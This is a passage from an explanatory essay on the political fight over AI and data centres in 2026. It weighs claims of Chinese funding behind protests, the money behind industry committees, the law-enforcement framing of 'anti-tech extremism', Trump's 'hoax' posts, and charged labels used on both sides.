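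The most specific accusation came from Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian television personality and the lead investor in Stratos, a planned 40,000-acre data centre in Utah. After hundreds of residents protested, O'Leary claimed to have found "two cells" working for the Chinese government: Alliance for a Better Utah, a non-profit, and Elevate Strategies, a political consultancy. Both denied it. A spokeswoman for the non-profit said O'Leary had claimed to have evidence of millions of dollars flowing from the Chinese Communist Party. Brumfiel reported that the group's tax records showed revenue of around $200,000 in 2024, about the same as in each of the previous ten years.

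O'Leary later said he had "no evidence" and now faces a defamation lawsuit, according to *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026). The 2024 records can't rule out a payment in 2026, but whoever makes such an accusation needs to provide the evidence.

China has tried to influence the debate in other ways. In June OpenAI banned a group of accounts, probably run by a private Chinese company for provincial governments, that had posed as Americans and posted AI-generated complaints about electricity prices. The posts got little attention, and OpenAI concluded that the campaign had little effect. That conclusion is fairly credible because OpenAI builds data centres and would benefit if people blamed China for the opposition.

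Alethea, a company that tracks online threats, found that Russian, Chinese and Iranian accounts and media were also spreading criticism of American data centres. Richards found that nearly all of Alethea's examples repeated or translated work by American journalists and researchers, including a PBS film and reports by Reuters. Alethea told Richards that it had not tried to measure the effect.

In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Masley (2026) describes the strongest remaining evidence for a Chinese role, which is that a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party funds some fringe American groups, such as CodePink. Some groups in this network have begun to campaign against data centres and have blocked them in one or two places. This outside funding is real, but it can't explain much of the national change in opinion. Masley cites Heatmap polls in which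 voters were evenly split on a local data centre in August 2025 but opposed one by 71 to 21 per cent the following May.

Safety campaigners do depend on large donors, though mostly openly. The Future of Life Institute received its largest gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Future of Life Institute also funds the publisher of Transformer, which reports on such groups, so some campaigners share funders with some of the journalists who cover them. But the donors' wealth doesn't show that the campaigners are insincere, and the residents who fill a town hall in Michigan have no connection to that money.

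The same test should apply to the industry's political groups. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta created separate committees to support candidates who favour its approach to AI. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards, so companies are funding both sides.

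| Group | Position | Main source of money | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance for a Better Utah | Accused of opposing Stratos for China | No foreign source shown | About $200,000 revenue in 2024 |
| PauseAI UK | Global pause | PauseAI Global | About £100,000 a year |
| Public First Action | More safeguards | Includes Anthropic | $20 million from Anthropic |
| Leading the Future | Against strict state rules | Investors and AI executives | More than $100 million pledged at launch |

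Leading the Future's initial pledges were about 500 times the Utah group's annual revenue. If outside money makes a campaign "manufactured", the description fits the industry's committees far better than it fits most local opponents. But a candidate Leading the Future supports may have opposed regulation before receiving any help. Critics who say the industry bought that candidate's opinion need evidence too, such as a change of position after receiving the money.

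### "Anti-tech extremists"

In May 2026 WIRED's *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* described more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports by the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and regional intelligence centres. According to SOFX, one report, from New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau, warned that widespread use of AI could lead to large protests, civil unrest and "anti-tech violent extremist activity". Another, from western Pennsylvania, listed environmental extremists among those who might attack data centres.

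The officials had some reason for concern. On 6 April a man fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre, and a note on the doorstep read "NO DATA CENTERS". The attack on Sam Altman's home came four days later. The Soufan Center (2025), which studies security threats, had warned the previous November that resistance to AI could produce violent splinter groups. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* argues that counterterrorism experts have concentrated on how extremists might use AI and neglected attacks on AI itself.

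The actions of a few attackers reveal little about the hundreds of groups that oppose data centres in 42 states. Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, notes that many of Gibson's constituents spoke against the project and only one used violence. "Extremist" is a fair description of someone who shoots at a politician's house, but a poor one of someone who calls for a zoning law at a meeting, however angrily.

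Police have not always distinguished critics of data centres, including speakers who may break a rule by refusing to leave the microphone, from people planning attacks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the city's police had monitored social media posts criticising data centres, and had described violent extremists as "likely interested in targeting" the sites. According to the Miami Herald, officers removed or arrested speakers at data-centre hearings in at least six states.

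Treating critics as suspects could also make violence more likely. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reported that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people feel desperate. Desperate people may be more dangerous if they also come to believe that nobody will listen to them at a public meeting.

Opponents sometimes misreport what officials have said. Weinberg wrote that Sebastian Gorka, the president's counterterrorism adviser, was explicitly targeting "anti-tech extremists". The White House strategy that Gorka released in May promises to identify and "map" violent political groups, but the passages quoted by The Washington Times describe these groups as anti-American, "radically pro-transgender" and anarchist, and don't mention technology. Weinberg may have combined the strategy with the intelligence reports, which WIRED covered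 in the same article. His worry is still understandable, because a separate presidential memorandum tells the Justice Department to target people with "anti-capitalism" beliefs, which some opponents of AI hold.

### President Trump and the "hoax"

On 14 September 2026 President Trump posted that the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity was a "HOAX", as were "all other things bad" about it, ABC News reported. He also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In another post, which RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reproduced, he claimed the title of "Hoax Buster" and compared the warnings to those about climate change.

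Suspicion of the companies is the most reasonable part of this. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested rules that could bankrupt them, and some of the industry's critics on the left are just as suspicious. But a hoax is a deliberate deception, and Amodei and Altman could be wrong about the danger without lying. Many of the scientists who share their fears have no AI product to sell. Trump also boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which makes little sense if every danger is imaginary.

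Ten days later, Raw Story's *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison* (2026) reported that Trump was portraying Americans who opposed AI and data centres as agents of China. According to the article, a new warning from the Justice Department had raised fears that the government might prosecute some of them. The evidence about Chinese funding does not support treating ordinary opponents this way.

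Trump's tone softened after that, though his policy changed much less. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but he still opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

The government has also changed its word for AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that hackers had been running "SI-enabled campaigns" against governments and companies since at least October. According to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order requires the agency to write in place of "artificial intelligence". Anyone who picks up this usage could easily mistake the bill to ban superintelligence for a ban on all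 AI. The warning is also hard to reconcile with the claim that "all other things bad" about AI are a hoax.

### "AI oligarchs" and "techno-fascism"

Opponents of AI also use loaded labels. Axios reported that Bernie Sanders attacked "AI oligarchs" at a press conference with union leaders in April 2026, naming Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Larry Ellison. An oligarch is a very rich person with great political power, and in some cases the label is fair. Musk, for example, spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Trump, and then worked in Trump's government.

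The label is less accurate as a description of how the industry behaves. Brockman has funded opposition to state regulation, while Amodei's company has funded the other side. Rich technology investors also don't always win. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although much of the industry wanted the ban. Sanders also said the men he named "want" to replace human workers. Some of them have predicted that AI will do most jobs, but that doesn't prove they want it to.

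"Techno-fascism" is a much stronger accusation. Weinberg uses it for a system he believes is taking hold almost everywhere, and reports that the Luddite Club and Pull The Plug have warned of it at their protests. Dan McQuillan also refers to a "techno-fascist takeover". The strongest argument for the term is that AI can replace officials who might refuse to watch and sort people. Police have monitored critics of data centres, which makes that fear more reasonable.

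But it is exaggerated as a description of the present. Fascist governments banned unions, opposition parties and independent courts. In 2026 American unions won new limits on AI, voters rejected data centres in dozens of local ballots, and several companies faced lawsuits over their products. Someone can warn that AI might help a government become fascist without claiming that it already has. Weinberg does not make this distinction, because he considers "the techno and the fascism" inseparable.

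Such labels may help draw people to a march, but they make it harder to see what a particular opponent has done. Pull The Plug wants people to judge it by its demand for citizens' assemblies instead of calling it anti-AI. An AI company could reasonably ask its critics to be just as specific and name the contract it signed, the data it took or the law it tried to block.
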